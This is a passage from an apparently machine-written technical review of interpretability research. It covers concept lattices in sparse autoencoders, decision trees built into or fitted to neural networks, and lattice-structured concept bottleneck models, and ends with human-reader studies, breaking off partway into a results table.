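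Only 5% of the 936 pairs of an autoencoder and a letter gave a node that matched the letter. For a match, the node had to contain at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and at least 70% of the node's own tokens had to start with it. In 55% of pairs, the node contained enough of the letter's tokens but too many others. These nodes typically contained 97% of the letter's tokens, but had 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter. Choosing the unit with the best F1 score instead of the smallest accepted unit also gave matches in only 5% of pairs.

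Zhang and colleagues describe the typical node as "the letter near the start", because many of the extra tokens have the letter in second place. Their examples for b fit this less well, since the letter comes fourth in "getBean" and fifth in "listBox", where it starts the second word of a name from computer code. No simple description fits the nodes closely. The language model Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule for the b node that scored an F1 of 0.93 on a selected set of test tokens but only 0.55 on the whole test vocabulary, because the selected set contained too few of the tokens that a broad rule wrongly includes.

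They then mapped 1,628 human concepts to nodes. Most were based on spelling, but 16 were lists of words such as weekdays and months. Some concepts contain others. For example, "starts with s" contains "starts with st". There were 58,104 such nested pairs across all autoencoders. Two of the columns below are controls, in which a random subset of the same size replaced the smaller concept.

| Result for the pair's nodes | All pairs | Two letters within one | Random control | Word list within group | Random control |
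|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller concept's node strictly inside the larger's | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 12.4% | 0.8% |
| Both have the same node | 39.4% | 38.2% | 64.1% | 20.7% | 79.0% |
| Order reversed | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Neither node inside the other | 29.3% | 26.8% | 1.4% | 59.8% | 13.4% |
| Larger concept has no useful node | 30.1% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The figure of 0.8% overstates the mismatch. About two thirds of the pairs consist of a three-letter beginning within a two-letter one, such as "str" within "st", and keeping their strict order would require a separate unit for almost every three-letter beginning. When the larger concept has a node, that node usually still contains the smaller concept. For two-letter beginnings within one-letter ones, it does so in 96% of cases.

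The pairs in which neither node contains the other are better evidence that the autoencoder has its own categories, because random subsets rarely produce such pairs. In one autoencoder, tokens that start with "tw" have the same node as tokens that start with "w". That node contains most of the "tw" tokens and is smaller than the node for "t". People would put "tw" only under "t", but among the autoencoder's units it belongs under both. Categories based on meaning can also differ from people's, since the node for a list such as weekdays often lies outside the node for "time".

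### Why a unit gets the wrong name

Researchers usually name a unit after the human concept that best fits the inputs that activate it. They can use the lattice to predict when this will fail. Suppose concept C has 100 inputs, concept B has 150 others, and the closure of C consists of all 250. The name "C" then has an F1 score of 2 × 100 / (100 + 250), or 0.57, while "B" scores 2 × 150 / (150 + 250), or 0.75. Someone looking for the best available units for C would therefore find a group whose best-fitting name is B. Researchers can foresee this from the closure of C, because it contains all of B.

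Zhang and colleagues tested this on twelve overlapping groups of points in a plane, treating each group as a human concept. When the closure of a concept contained another whole concept, the best-fitting name was wrong in 83% of cases with ReLU autoencoders and 80% with Top-K. When it contained no other concept but lay within another's closure, these error rates were 2.5% and 4.8%. In 70% to 74% of the errors, the wrong name belonged to the other concept with the largest share of its points inside the closure.

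This warning works only for concepts on the researcher's list. In Gemma-2-2B, 61% of the letters had a node that contained no other whole letter and so would pass such a check, but only 5% had a node that matched the letter. Nobody had listed a concept for the extra tokens in the b node, for example. A researcher therefore also has to look at the extra inputs.

Another risk is that an apparent hierarchy can come from the positions of the data and the way the autoencoder divides the space. The twelve groups in the artificial data had no hierarchy, but the lattice still placed some above others. The closures of inner groups contained 92% to 95% of the neighbouring group further out, while the closures of outer groups contained only 70% to 73% of the neighbouring group further in.

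### Hierarchies among the units

Another approach is to start from the units and check whether their order makes sense to people. Zhang and colleagues define a unit's upper unit as the smallest other unit that is active on at least 70% of the first unit's tokens. For example, the units for Reuters and CNN share an upper unit for news media.

To test such pairs, Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote a rule for each unit from sample tokens and applied it to new ones. A pair passed if the upper unit's rule accepted the lower unit's tokens and the lower unit's rule rejected the upper unit's other tokens. When the upper unit was active on less than 1% of all tokens, 70% of 40 pairs passed as true hypernyms, meaning the lower unit describes a kind of what the upper unit describes. The share fell to 32% for upper units active on 1% to 10% of tokens, and to 3% for those active on more than 10%. No control pairs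 passed. But 87% of the units that have an upper unit are in the last group, so most of the order does not consist of meaningful categories.

Formal concepts that combine two units can also be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of units that were active together far more often than expected by chance. For 31% of the pairs, a short rule described the shared tokens well. In one pair, one unit was active on ancient names and the other on words for outdated things, and both were active on words such as "ancient" and "fossil". In six pairs, the shared tokens had no recognisable pattern.

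The order among units depends on how many the autoencoder allows to be active. In one series of Top-K autoencoders with 65,000 units, a unit for part of a letter activated together with the letter's main unit 41% of the time when K was 40, 91% when K was 160, and 99% when K was 640. The low figure at 40 reflects feature absorption, in which a specific unit takes the place of a general one. In a smaller autoencoder, the main unit for s missed 682 test tokens that start with s, and a unit for "st" took its place on 306 of them. The "st" unit was also active on "estanding" and "RestController", so it was not just a narrower version of the s unit.

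Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found similar problems with images. They trained six types of autoencoder on vectors from three image-processing networks. They linked a specific unit to a general one if the general unit was active in at least 90% of the cases where the specific unit was active, weighted by how strongly the specific unit was active. Some of the groups made sense, such as one with birds at the top and chickens below, divided into roosters, hens and eggs, though it also included angels among the birds. Another group had swimming pools and billiard tables together under "pool", probably because the image network had also learned from captions.

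Most of the hierarchies for CLIP, the network that produced these two examples, had only two levels. One type of autoencoder reached five or six levels, but about 1,700 of its units were near-duplicates, each active on mostly the same images as another unit under the same parent. Grandien and colleagues also found a soft form of absorption, in which the general unit stays active but weakens as the specific unit becomes more active.

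The strongest sign that a hierarchy can depend on the autoencoder is that one type, which rebuilds each vector in a series of steps, had no hierarchy by this method. It left only 6% of the variance in CLIP's vectors unexplained, compared with 11% to 14% for the other five types, and CLIP and the images were the same in every case. A hierarchy of units therefore can't be treated as a property of the original network unless other types of autoencoder produce it too.

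### How far the two findings conflict

Xiong concludes that language models organise their knowledge in a lattice that matches human categories, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that human categories rarely have matching units. Most of the evidence for the two conclusions is compatible, because Xiong starts from attributes that people can name and fits a direction to each, whereas Zhang and colleagues start from units that an autoencoder learned without labels.

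Both results can hold for the same vectors. Before testing the autoencoders, Zhang and colleagues fitted one direction per letter to Gemma-2-2B's vectors, much as Xiong did for attributes. These directions identified the first letter of 95.8% of test tokens, although only 5% of the letters matched a node. The vectors contained information about first letters, but the autoencoders didn't have a separate unit for each letter.

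The two studies disagree mainly about whether the model itself uses the human hierarchy. Xiong's scores support only the claim that many human attributes can be read from the vectors. Zhang and colleagues' mismatches come from autoencoders, so they don't rule out a human-like hierarchy in the model. Their main test also concerns spelling, while Xiong's concerns meaning. Zhang and colleagues do cover meaning, but with only 16 word lists. Applying both methods to the same WordNet terms in the same model would give a fairer comparison.

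Neither kind of lattice yet gives the rule behind a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues gave the model examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new token, and recorded the model's vector at that token, before the model had to name its first letter. The lattice shows which units are active at this point, but not which of them the model needs to answer correctly. Identifying those units would take interventions like the ones on OthelloGPT. Xiong suggests, but has not run, a related experiment that would steer the model's output by pushing a vector towards two attributes at once.

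## Networks trained to follow a tree or a lattice

A surrogate such as a TREPAN tree can give different outputs from the network it explains, and anyone who builds a lattice from a trained layer has to name the neurons afterwards. Researchers can avoid both problems by training the network to use a tree or a set of named attributes in its decision. That part of the explanation is then one of the network's own calculations, so it can't differ from what the network does. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into the inputs of this calculation, are still as hard to read.

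### A tree in place of the last layer

Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, replace the last layer of an image classifier with a tree that has one leaf for each class. They call the result a neural-backed decision tree and build it in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network. Its last layer has one row of weights for each class.
2. Scale the rows to the same length and repeatedly join the most similar classes or groups, until one tree contains them all.
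3. Give each inner node the average of the rows of all the classes below it.
4. Train the network again with an additional loss, which is low when the tree gives the right class a high probability.

At each node, the network multiplies the image's features by the row of each child and turns the results into probabilities. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path. Here is a made-up example in which the ordinary last layer would give totals of 4.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog, 3.0 for car and 2.8 for truck:

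| Node | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Root | animal (average 2.5): 40% | vehicle (average 2.9): 60% |
| Animal | cat: 95% | dog: 5% |
| Vehicle | car: 55% | truck: 45% |

The soft method predicts "cat", with a probability of 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38, over "car", with 0.33. Following the more likely branch at each node would lead to "car" instead. Wan and colleagues chose the soft method because a confident decision lower in the tree can make up for an uncertain one at the root. But the explanation for "cat" then includes "animal", the less likely branch at the root.

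In the example, Wan and colleagues' software calculates the score for "animal" by averaging the totals for cat and dog, so the network doesn't identify an animal first and then determine which kind it is. The tree shows exactly how the class totals lead to the answer, but not the order in which the network recognises things.

These are the accuracies for ResNet18, a common image network:

| Data set | Original network | Tree without step 4 | Tree after step 4 | Network after step 4, used without the tree |
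|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes) | 94.97% | 94.38% | 94.82% | not reported |
| CIFAR100 (100 classes) | 75.92% | 61.93% | 77.09% | 76.96% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 64.13% | 45.51% | 64.23% | 66.55% |

Without the additional training, the tree disagrees with the original network on at least 14% of CIFAR100 images, so it would be a poor explanation of that network. The training produces a different network that suits the tree, and the tree is then almost as accurate as the original network. The last column is a stricter comparison because it uses the retrained network with its ordinary last layer. Compared with that network, the tree loses no accuracy on CIFAR100 but loses 2.3 percentage points on TinyImageNet. On the full ImageNet, with a stronger network, the tree reached 76.60% accuracy and the original 77.23%.

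Taking the more likely branch at each node lowers accuracy on CIFAR100 from 77.09% to 74.29%. A reader who follows the tree in this usual way therefore gets a different answer than the network does for at least 2.8% of images.

### What the nodes are called and what they do

The inner nodes come from weights and have no names. Wan and colleagues name each one with the most specific WordNet term that covers all the classes below it, so a node above cat and dog becomes "mammal". Only the names depend on WordNet, although *From GNNs to Trees* (2025) describes the method itself as dependent on it. Wan and colleagues also tried using WordNet's own hierarchy as the tree, and accuracy on CIFAR100 fell to 74.08%.

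WordNet has no terms for some of the groups that the weights produce, such as pencils and wires, which are both cylindrical, or fish and boats, which both appear in water. *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020), a plain-language account, reports that the researchers could name only some of the nodes on ImageNet. A weaker network can also produce groups that make little sense. ResNet10, which was four percentage points less accurate on CIFAR10 than the best network they used, grouped frog, cat and airplane together.

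To test a node's name, Wan and colleagues showed the network images from classes it had never seen. For example, if a node separates animals from vehicles, it should send elephants to the animal side. They ran this test on four nodes of a tree trained on CIFAR10. For comparison, they checked whether the original network's final answer belonged to the right group.

| Names of the two branches | Unseen classes | Original network | Node in the tree |
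|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, vehicle | 71 | 66.08% | 74.79% |
| Placental, vertebrate | 36 | 45.50% | 54.89% |
| Carnivore, ungulate | 19 | 51.37% | 67.78% |
| Motor vehicle, craft | 9 | 69.33% | 77.78% |

The names fit better than chance, but "animal or vehicle" gives the wrong branch for a quarter of the images. The options in the second pair overlap, since every placental mammal is a vertebrate. The comparison also favours the tree in the last three rows, because a node has to choose one of its two branches, while the original network can give an answer that belongs to neither, such as "truck" for a picture of a wolf.

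Some mistakes show that a node responds to features its name doesn't mention. The network classified 88% of seashore pictures as vehicles with a blue background, mostly as ships, although the pictures contained no vehicle. Water evidently makes the network more likely to choose "vehicle", which a reader would not learn from the path "vehicle, ship" alone.

### Surveys on the trees

Wan and colleagues also surveyed people to compare the trees with saliency maps, which are heat maps of the pixels that most affected a network's answer. In the first survey, each person saw explanations for three images and had to say which image the network had got wrong. People were correct in 237 of 600 responses with the trees and 87 of 600 with saliency maps.

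Wan and colleagues describe this as nearly three times better. But picking one of three images at random would give about 200 correct responses, so the trees helped only a little and the saliency maps did worse than guessing. This is partly because the survey left out the last decision on each path, where about 37% of the tree's errors occur.

In the second survey, people classified very blurred images. They saw one suggestion from the tree and a different one from the original network, shown with a saliency map. Each was right for 30% of the images, and both were wrong for the other 40%. People agreed with the tree in 312 of 600 responses and with the original network in 167. Wan and colleagues see this as a gain in trust, but accuracy does not justify the extra trust because the tree and the network were right equally often.

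The third survey points to the same problem. It asked people which explanation they trusted more for images on which both networks gave the same answer. Of those who chose one, 65.9% preferred the tree's, rising to 73.5% when the shared answer was wrong. This suggests that a convincing explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

### Other ways to combine trees and networks

An earlier method, tree regularisation, keeps the network's layers unchanged but trains the network to be easy for a small decision tree to copy. In *Beyond Sparsity*, Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) repeatedly fit a tree to the network's answers during training and penalise the network for the average number of questions on a path through the tree. Training depends on how small changes in the weights affect this penalty, which can't be calculated from the tree, so a second, small network learns to estimate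 the average path length from the weights. On records of patients with sepsis or HIV, the final trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. An intensive care clinician found it sensible that one tree used measures of breathing to predict the need for a ventilator. Another tree predicted high mortality for some young patients without organ failure, which led the researchers to look for missing variables. These trees are still surrogates, because the network doesn't use them to make decisions. In a follow-up paper, *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu and Parbhoo (2019) allow a separate small tree for each of several predefined groups of inputs where one tree would fit poorly.

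Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025) build hybrids in which the tree itself makes the decision. They keep a trained network's convolutional layers, fit a tree to the outputs of the layers that follow, and then replace those later layers with the tree. They can't train the tree and the convolutional layers together, because a small change in a feature usually leaves an input at the same leaf, so the tree's output doesn't show how to adjust the convolutional layers.

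The trees are small, often with one leaf per class. But questions near the root use far more features than lower ones when the weights in the questions carry an ordinary penalty, because more training images pass through the root and mistakes there count for more relative to the penalty. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore multiply the penalty at each node by t^α, where t is the number of training images that reach the node. With α = 1, a root with 10,000 images has ten times the penalty of a node with 1,000.

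They also examine the step from pixels to features. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, one neuron helps to tell shoes from bags by responding to an area where a bag has a corner and a shoe leaves a gap. They used this kind of information to edit a misclassified picture so that the network classified it correctly. Such an edit tests what a feature responds to, which the tree alone can't show.

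Another approach makes the tree's questions gradual, so that the tree and the network can learn together. *On the fusion of soft-decision-trees and concept-based models* (2024) does this with a tree whose inputs are human concepts that a convolutional network extracts. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán consider such trees black boxes, for the same reason that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's gradual trees are hard to follow. Their objection partly applies to Wan and colleagues' trees, which give every path a probability. In *Neurosymbolic Decision Trees* (2025), Möller, Norlander and colleagues study how to learn the logical structure of such a model as well as its neural parts.

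### A lattice as a wiring plan

A tree or a lattice can also determine which neurons a network has and how they connect. *Symbolic Branch Networks* (2025) cites EntropyNets as an early example, in which a decision tree becomes a network with a fixed pattern of connections. In 2017, Kuznetsov, Makhazhanov and Ushakov proposed doing the same with a concept lattice. *Training Neural Networks Based on Formal Concepts* (Kuznetsov and Zueva, 2024) extended the idea in a method called FCA-CLNet.

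FCA-CLNet first groups the attributes by meaning. For bank customers, one group could be personal details and another the ability to repay a loan. It then clusters the customers separately on each group, and each cluster becomes a yes-or-no column in a table. From this table, it builds a lattice in which the extent of a formal concept contains every object with at least one attribute in the intent, instead of all of them as in the lattices used so far. Each formal concept is therefore an OR of its attributes, not an AND. Finally, the method selects the ten formal concepts that best predict the true labels. Each becomes a hidden neuron, and ordinary training sets the weights.

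Kuznetsov and Zueva tried eight versions on each of three data sets. The best F1 scores, averaged across classes and weighted by class size, were 0.86 for credit approval, 0.76 for wine quality and 0.79 for mammography. The best of five standard methods scored 0.74, 0.81 and 0.84, respectively.

A reader can see from the lattice which inputs a neuron can receive, but the weights on those inputs come from training. For example, if a neuron stands for "cluster 1 or cluster 2" and training gives cluster 2 a negative weight, the neuron becomes less active for customers in cluster 2, even though its label includes them. One could check for this by comparing each trained neuron's activity with the extent of its formal concept, but Kuznetsov and Zueva report only how well the network predicts.

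### Matching lattice levels to network depth

A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, first predicts named attributes from an image and then predicts the class from those attributes. For example, it might classify a bird as a duck because of a white body and a flat yellow bill. Such models usually predict all their attributes at one point, just before the final classification. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) introduces FoCA-CBM, which instead uses a lattice to predict general attributes in earlier layers and specific ones in later layers.

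The formal context has classes as rows and attributes as columns, so a formal concept such as ({cat, tiger}, {animal, vertebrate, feline}) lies below ({dog, cat, tiger}, {animal, vertebrate}). The sizes of the lattices differ greatly:

| Data set | Classes | Attributes | Source of the attributes | Formal concepts | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AwA2 (animals) | 50 | 85 | experts | 64,315 | 26 |
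| CIFAR100 | 100 | 700 | GPT-3 | 915 | 10 |
| ImageNet100 | 100 | 700 | GPT-3 | 1,593 | 10 |

AwA2 has the fewest attributes but by far the largest lattice, because 37% of the cells in its table have a cross, compared with fewer than 3% in the other two tables.

To match lattice levels to blocks of layers, Vemuri and colleagues measure each block's class-cluster density. They sort the block's outputs for the training images into as many clusters as there are classes, then count how many different classes an average cluster contains. Clusters in early blocks contain more classes than those in late blocks. The corresponding number for a lattice level is the average number of classes in its concepts' extents. The method pairs a block with a level where this number is at least as high as the block's density.

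Each chosen block gets two additional parts. One predicts every attribute that appears in any intent at its level. The other uses these predictions to score the classes. Its target is a class group, which consists of all the classes that share an extent with the true class at that level. If the extents are {dog, cat}, {cat, tiger} and {tiger, zebra}, the group for a picture of a cat is {dog, cat, tiger}. Training minimises

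α × (attribute losses) + β × (group losses) + (loss for the final class)

with both α and β at 0.01 in the best version for ImageNet100.

The model also multiplies each class's new score s by σ(r), where r is the class's score at the previous level and σ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. This is meant to suppress classes that an earlier level has ruled out, but it does so only when s is positive. If two classes both have a new score of −3, and σ(r) is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, their final scores are −2.7 and −0.3, so the class that the earlier level ruled out ranks higher.

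Vemuri and colleagues prove that the class groups can only shrink from general to specific levels. The proof assumes that every formal concept has another concept above it at the next level, which is not always true. Suppose lions and tigers share the attribute "feline" and boats share nothing with either. The level above the single classes then contains only {lion, tiger}. The boat's group at that level is therefore empty, so training would teach the model to rule out boats in pictures of boats.

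### Accuracy, clusters and corrections

The main experiments use only two levels of each lattice, a general one and one with the individual classes. The table compares FoCA-CBM with a standard bottleneck model, a concept embedding model (which represents each attribute by several numbers) and a simpler version that places both attribute sets after the last block. Impurity measures how mixed the classes are within clusters, averaged over the blocks, and is 0 when each cluster contains a single class.

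| Model | Accuracy: ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 | Impurity: ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 88.27% | 90.36% | 76.63% | 0.662 | 0.628 | 0.712 |
| Concept embedding | 86.51% | 93.11% | 77.32% | 0.678 | 0.646 | 0.811 |
| Both sets after the last block | 88.36% | 88.26% | 82.41% | 0.665 | 0.659 | 0.688 |
| FoCA-CBM | 91.88% | 92.13% | 79.47% | 0.573 | 0.571 | 0.622 |

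FoCA-CBM is more accurate than the standard bottleneck model on all three data sets. But on CIFAR100 the simpler version does better, so spreading the attributes over the network's depth doesn't always help. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary network without attributes, so it doesn't measure how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy.

The clusters improve on every data set and separate gradually. In one example, the second block groups animals associated with water, the third groups a set of birds, and the last isolates black swans. The improvement is partly expected, because the group losses train earlier blocks to separate classes and the impurity score measures that separation.

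The choice of level matters moderately, as accuracy on CIFAR100 fell from 79.70% to 73.91% when a much more general level replaced the best one. It is less clear whether the levels need to come from a lattice. Vemuri and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write a two-level hierarchy of attributes, and the resulting models scored 91.47%, 92.67% and 80.35%, about the same as with the lattice. In another test, training with random class groups reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 from 91.36% to 28.96%, but half of the group labels were wrong, so the test mainly shows that wrong labels reduce accuracy.

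The most useful evidence about faithfulness comes from correcting attributes by hand, which shows that the attributes influence the answer. Vemuri and colleagues took misclassified images and found the level at which the true class had dropped out of the predicted group. Changing attributes at that level corrected more mistakes than changing them at the last level, in all four random sets of images. If the model confuses a dog with an elephant, for example, correcting a general attribute helps more than correcting a specific one.

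Correcting an attribute in an early block has a limited effect, though, because the next block receives that block's outputs, not its attributes. Changing "reptile" from no to yes alters the class scores that the model carries forward, but the later blocks still process the same image features.

### From pixels to "striped"

Even if a classifier uses only named attributes, a reader still has to know what the attribute units respond to. These three data sets assign attributes to whole classes rather than to individual images, so every picture of a white stork has the label "long red legs", even when the legs are hidden. A unit can therefore learn the label "striped" by recognising tigers and zebras, without detecting any stripes. In that case, the explanation "zebra, because it is striped" is backwards, because the network labels the animal as striped after recognising it as a zebra.

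Some of GPT-3's labels make this more likely. GPT-3 lists a keeper, a fence and a heat lamp among the attributes of the Komodo dragon, and it labels the electric ray as both a fish and a mammal. A unit can match the label "mammal" for the electric ray only by learning this fish as an exception.

The units can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, which researchers call concept leakage. In FoCA-CBM, the class scores depend on the exact value of each attribute, not only on whether it counts as present. If "striped" is usually 0.91 for zebras and 0.97 for tigers, the classifier can use the difference to tell them apart, although a reader sees "yes" in both cases.

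Vemuri and colleagues tested for leakage by switching off 1% of the attributes at random:

| Source of the levels | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 91.88% → 60.57% | 92.13% → 91.51% | 79.47% → 51.06% |
| GPT-4 | 91.47% → 89.20% | 92.67% → 92.30% | 80.35% → 76.16% |

They reason that a model that really depends on its attributes should lose accuracy when some are removed, so they read the large drops as a sign of little leakage. But the drops look too large to support that reading. On ImageNet100, removing 1% of the attributes means removing seven of 700, and an average class has only 18. If the seven were drawn from the whole list, about 83% of classes would lose none of the attributes they have. Accuracy still fell by 31 percentage points, so many of the new errors must involve attributes that the pictured class lacks. This suggests that the classifier relies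 on the exact values of absent attributes, which is a form of leakage. On AwA2, 1% is a single attribute, too few to show much either way.

Other results for ImageNet100 are also consistent with leakage. Vemuri and colleagues normally train the attribute units and the classifiers together, so the units can adapt to whatever helps classification. When they trained the two parts independently, accuracy fell from 91.88% to 77.54%. They attribute the drop to errors that build up from level to level and to the lost coordination between levels. Leakage would have the same effect, because independent training does not reward the units for carrying additional information about the class.

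Attribute accuracy and class accuracy also conflict. Raising α from 0.01 to 1 increased attribute accuracy from 88.48% to 95.21% but reduced class accuracy from 91.92% to about 88%. Even 95.21% may be poor, because always answering "no" would score about 97.4% if attribute accuracy is the plain share of correct answers over all 700 attributes.

Labels for individual images would be a better basis for these explanations, because the same class would appear both with and without an attribute. One could also test the units directly, for instance by removing the stripes from a picture of a zebra or by using a picture of a striped animal from a class that was not in the training data.

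## What experiments with human readers have found

Researchers often count a model as interpretable simply because it is a tree or a set of rules. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) gives this as the reason why they so rarely study interpretability itself. The experiments that do involve readers test different abilities:

- following: finding the answer that a tree or lattice gives for one case
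- predicting: finding the answer that the network gives for a new case
- fault-finding: noticing where the network is wrong

Following an explanation, predicting a unit's answers and spotting its wrong answers are separate abilities. Someone who knows the two-of-three unit only through the question "a on?" can follow that question perfectly but will sometimes predict the unit's answer wrongly. With the full tree, the same person can predict every answer but can't tell from the tree which answers are wrong.

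### Tables, trees and rules

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared these three formats. A decision table lists combinations of conditions and gives an answer for each. In a "single-hit" table, every case matches exactly one combination, so the six paths of the two-of-three tree could serve as its rows.

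The participants were business students who had not used any of the formats before. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and decided whether two models were equivalent. Huysmans and colleagues recorded how often the students were right, how long they took and how confident they were. The results favoured single-hit tables, as Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) summarise in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*

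The classification task tests whether people can follow given rules, and no participant had to predict a neural network's output. The result should still apply to surrogates, because reading a table takes the same work whether its rules come from data or from a network. Mues, Huysmans and colleagues (2004), in *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams*, had already put rules extracted from a neural network into tables. They compared how compactly different formats could represent the rules but did not test how well people could read them.

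A table and a tree can contain the same conditions, so a count of conditions can't capture a difference between the formats. The task of comparing two models also matters for surrogates. The two-of-three unit has twelve equivalent trees, and a reader who doesn't notice that two of them are equivalent may think they describe different networks.

### Reading trees about animals

Piltaver and colleagues kept the format fixed and varied the tree, which had between 3 and 11 leaves. They used the zoo data, which cover 101 animals in seven classes, so that everyone would know the subject. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered all 98 questions: 26 students, 19 data-mining experts and 7 other computing specialists. The other 17 did only the classification task.

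| Task | Questions | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Say which attributes would have to change for the animal to get another class | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Find an unusual property of a class, such as birds that can't fly | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

People could almost always follow a case through the tree to its answer, but they had more trouble with questions about the whole tree. Experience also mattered more on the harder tasks. Experts found the unusual property 89% of the time, and students found it 64% of the time. Tests on students alone, like those of Huysmans and colleagues, may therefore underestimate what experienced readers can do.

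These trees came from data, so the experiment did not directly test how well people can predict a network. If people read TREPAN's heart disease tree, which has 94.1% fidelity, as accurately as they classified animals (97.6%), they would predict the network about 92% of the time, provided their mistakes are unrelated to the tree's. This estimate may be optimistic, because the animal trees fitted what people already knew, while a tree fitted to a network can contain rules that a reader finds implausible.

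### Whether size predicts performance

Readers' effort depended most on the depth of the question, meaning the number of levels of the tree they had to go down to answer it. In the classification task, deeper questions took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons, and people rated them significantly harder in 16 of 18. Additional leaves also slowed people down, except when the answer was close to the root. Neither depth nor the number of leaves had a statistically significant effect on how often people were right.

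Size was much better at predicting opinions. Participants rated how comprehensible eleven of the trees were, and the average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.88 with the number of nodes. But all eleven trees covered the same subject in the same visual style, so they differed in little besides structure. The correlations would probably be lower for trees that also differed in subject or wording.

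The trees may also have been too small to cause many mistakes. TREPAN's trees in Craven and Shavlik's experiments had about 9 to 12 internal nodes, at or slightly above the top of this range. With trees of up to 30 internal nodes, readers did make more mistakes and take longer as the trees became more complex. TREPAN and an extension of it extracted these trees from networks. The extension gives priority to questions about general features over questions about specific ones. Its trees were nearly the same size as TREPAN's, but people read them faster and more accurately.

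Piltaver and colleagues propose a measure that weights each leaf by the share of cases that reach it. For each leaf, they add up the number of branches at every question on the way there and multiply the sum by that share. They then add the results for all leaves. This measure had a correlation of 0.94 with readers' ratings. When every question has two branches, it equals twice the average number of questions per case. Wu, Hughes and colleagues penalise the same average in tree regularisation, so the ratings give some support to their choice.

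Participants also compared pairs of trees directly on a scale from −3 to 3, where 3 means the preferred version is much more comprehensible.

| Preferred version | Other version | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured diagram | Plain text | 2.31 |
| 4 leaves | 10 leaves | 1.92 |
| Meaningful names | Meaningless names | 1.54 |
| Shallow branches on the left, deep ones on the right | Random order | 0.56 |

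Meaningful names made nearly as much difference as cutting a tree from ten leaves to four. This suggests that trees that test unnamed neurons, such as those fitted to Hanika and Hirth's signs, are harder to understand, and pruning them doesn't supply the missing names.

Negation made an even larger difference than depth or the number of leaves. People took longer and made more mistakes when they had to check a negated statement. If negated conditions inside a tree cause similar trouble, the needless "not b" in the two-of-three tree makes the tree harder to read than you would expect from one symbol.

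The animal trees had no m-of-n tests, so results from them can't show whether TREPAN's low node counts or its higher symbol counts better indicate how readable its trees are.

### Following a tree distilled from a game-playing network

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) gave people a decision tree fitted to a network that plays the maze game Ms. Pac-Man. The network had learned which move to make through reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. One part of the network turns each screen into 16 numbers, and the tree predicts the network's move from these numbers.

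Qian and colleagues gave fifty people the tree and the feature values for four situations, and asked them to work out which move the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

Answers counted as correct if they matched the tree rather than the network, so the experiment tested only whether participants could follow the tree. Qian and colleagues present the results as charts and conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust. But every participant saw the same tree, so the experiment can't show whether another explanation would have worked better.

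The published questions also don't fit the published tree. They give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, but the tree starts with feature 13, so a reader has to assume a value to get past the root. Most of the values are in the thousands, while the thresholds on the path that Qian and colleagues work through are all below 21. The questions may come from an earlier version of the tree. The published tree also stops after three levels, while the fidelity and game scores are for the full tree.

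Even someone who follows such a tree correctly learns little about the game, because a condition like "feature 13 is above 0.81" doesn't identify anything in it, such as a ghost or a wall. Qian and colleagues had a language model explain one path in words, but it mostly repeated which features were above or below their thresholds. They list the features' lack of clear meaning as a limitation.

Their results for a different game, in which the network lands a spacecraft, show that a reader can follow a tree correctly and still mispredict the network. One tree agreed with its network in 78.0% of situations, so a reader who followed it without error would name the wrong move in the other 22%. The tree also earned only 45.6% of the network's score when it played the game. A logistic regression model agreed with the network less often, in 73.0% of situations, but earned almost twice the network's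 score. Fidelity, the share of situations in which a model agrees with the network, counts all disagreements equally, although some moves matter far more than others.

### Predicting a network with and without its tree

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) directly measured how well people could predict neural networks' decisions. They recruited 43 people through a university mailing list. The networks classified incomes, house prices and heart disease patients, using four or five features for each task. The decision trees had at most four levels.

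For each task, participants saw 20 cases. They guessed the network's answer without the tree, guessed again while looking at the tree, and then saw the network's answer and the correct one. Fifteen people could only read the tree. Another 14 wrote and edited the rules themselves, and the last 14 did so with help from a program called CoExplain.

CoExplain turns a person's tree into a network. Each question becomes two neurons, one for "true" and one for "false". Another neuron joins two conditions with values p and q by calculating max(0, p + q − 1), as the units of the pair-checking network do. Ordinary training can then adjust the thresholds or rearrange the rules, with a penalty for moving too far from the person's version. CoExplain then fits a new tree to the trained network.

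The table shows how often participants predicted the network correctly.

| Task | Read only: no tree | Read only: with tree | Edit: no tree | Edit: with tree | CoExplain: no tree | CoExplain: with tree |
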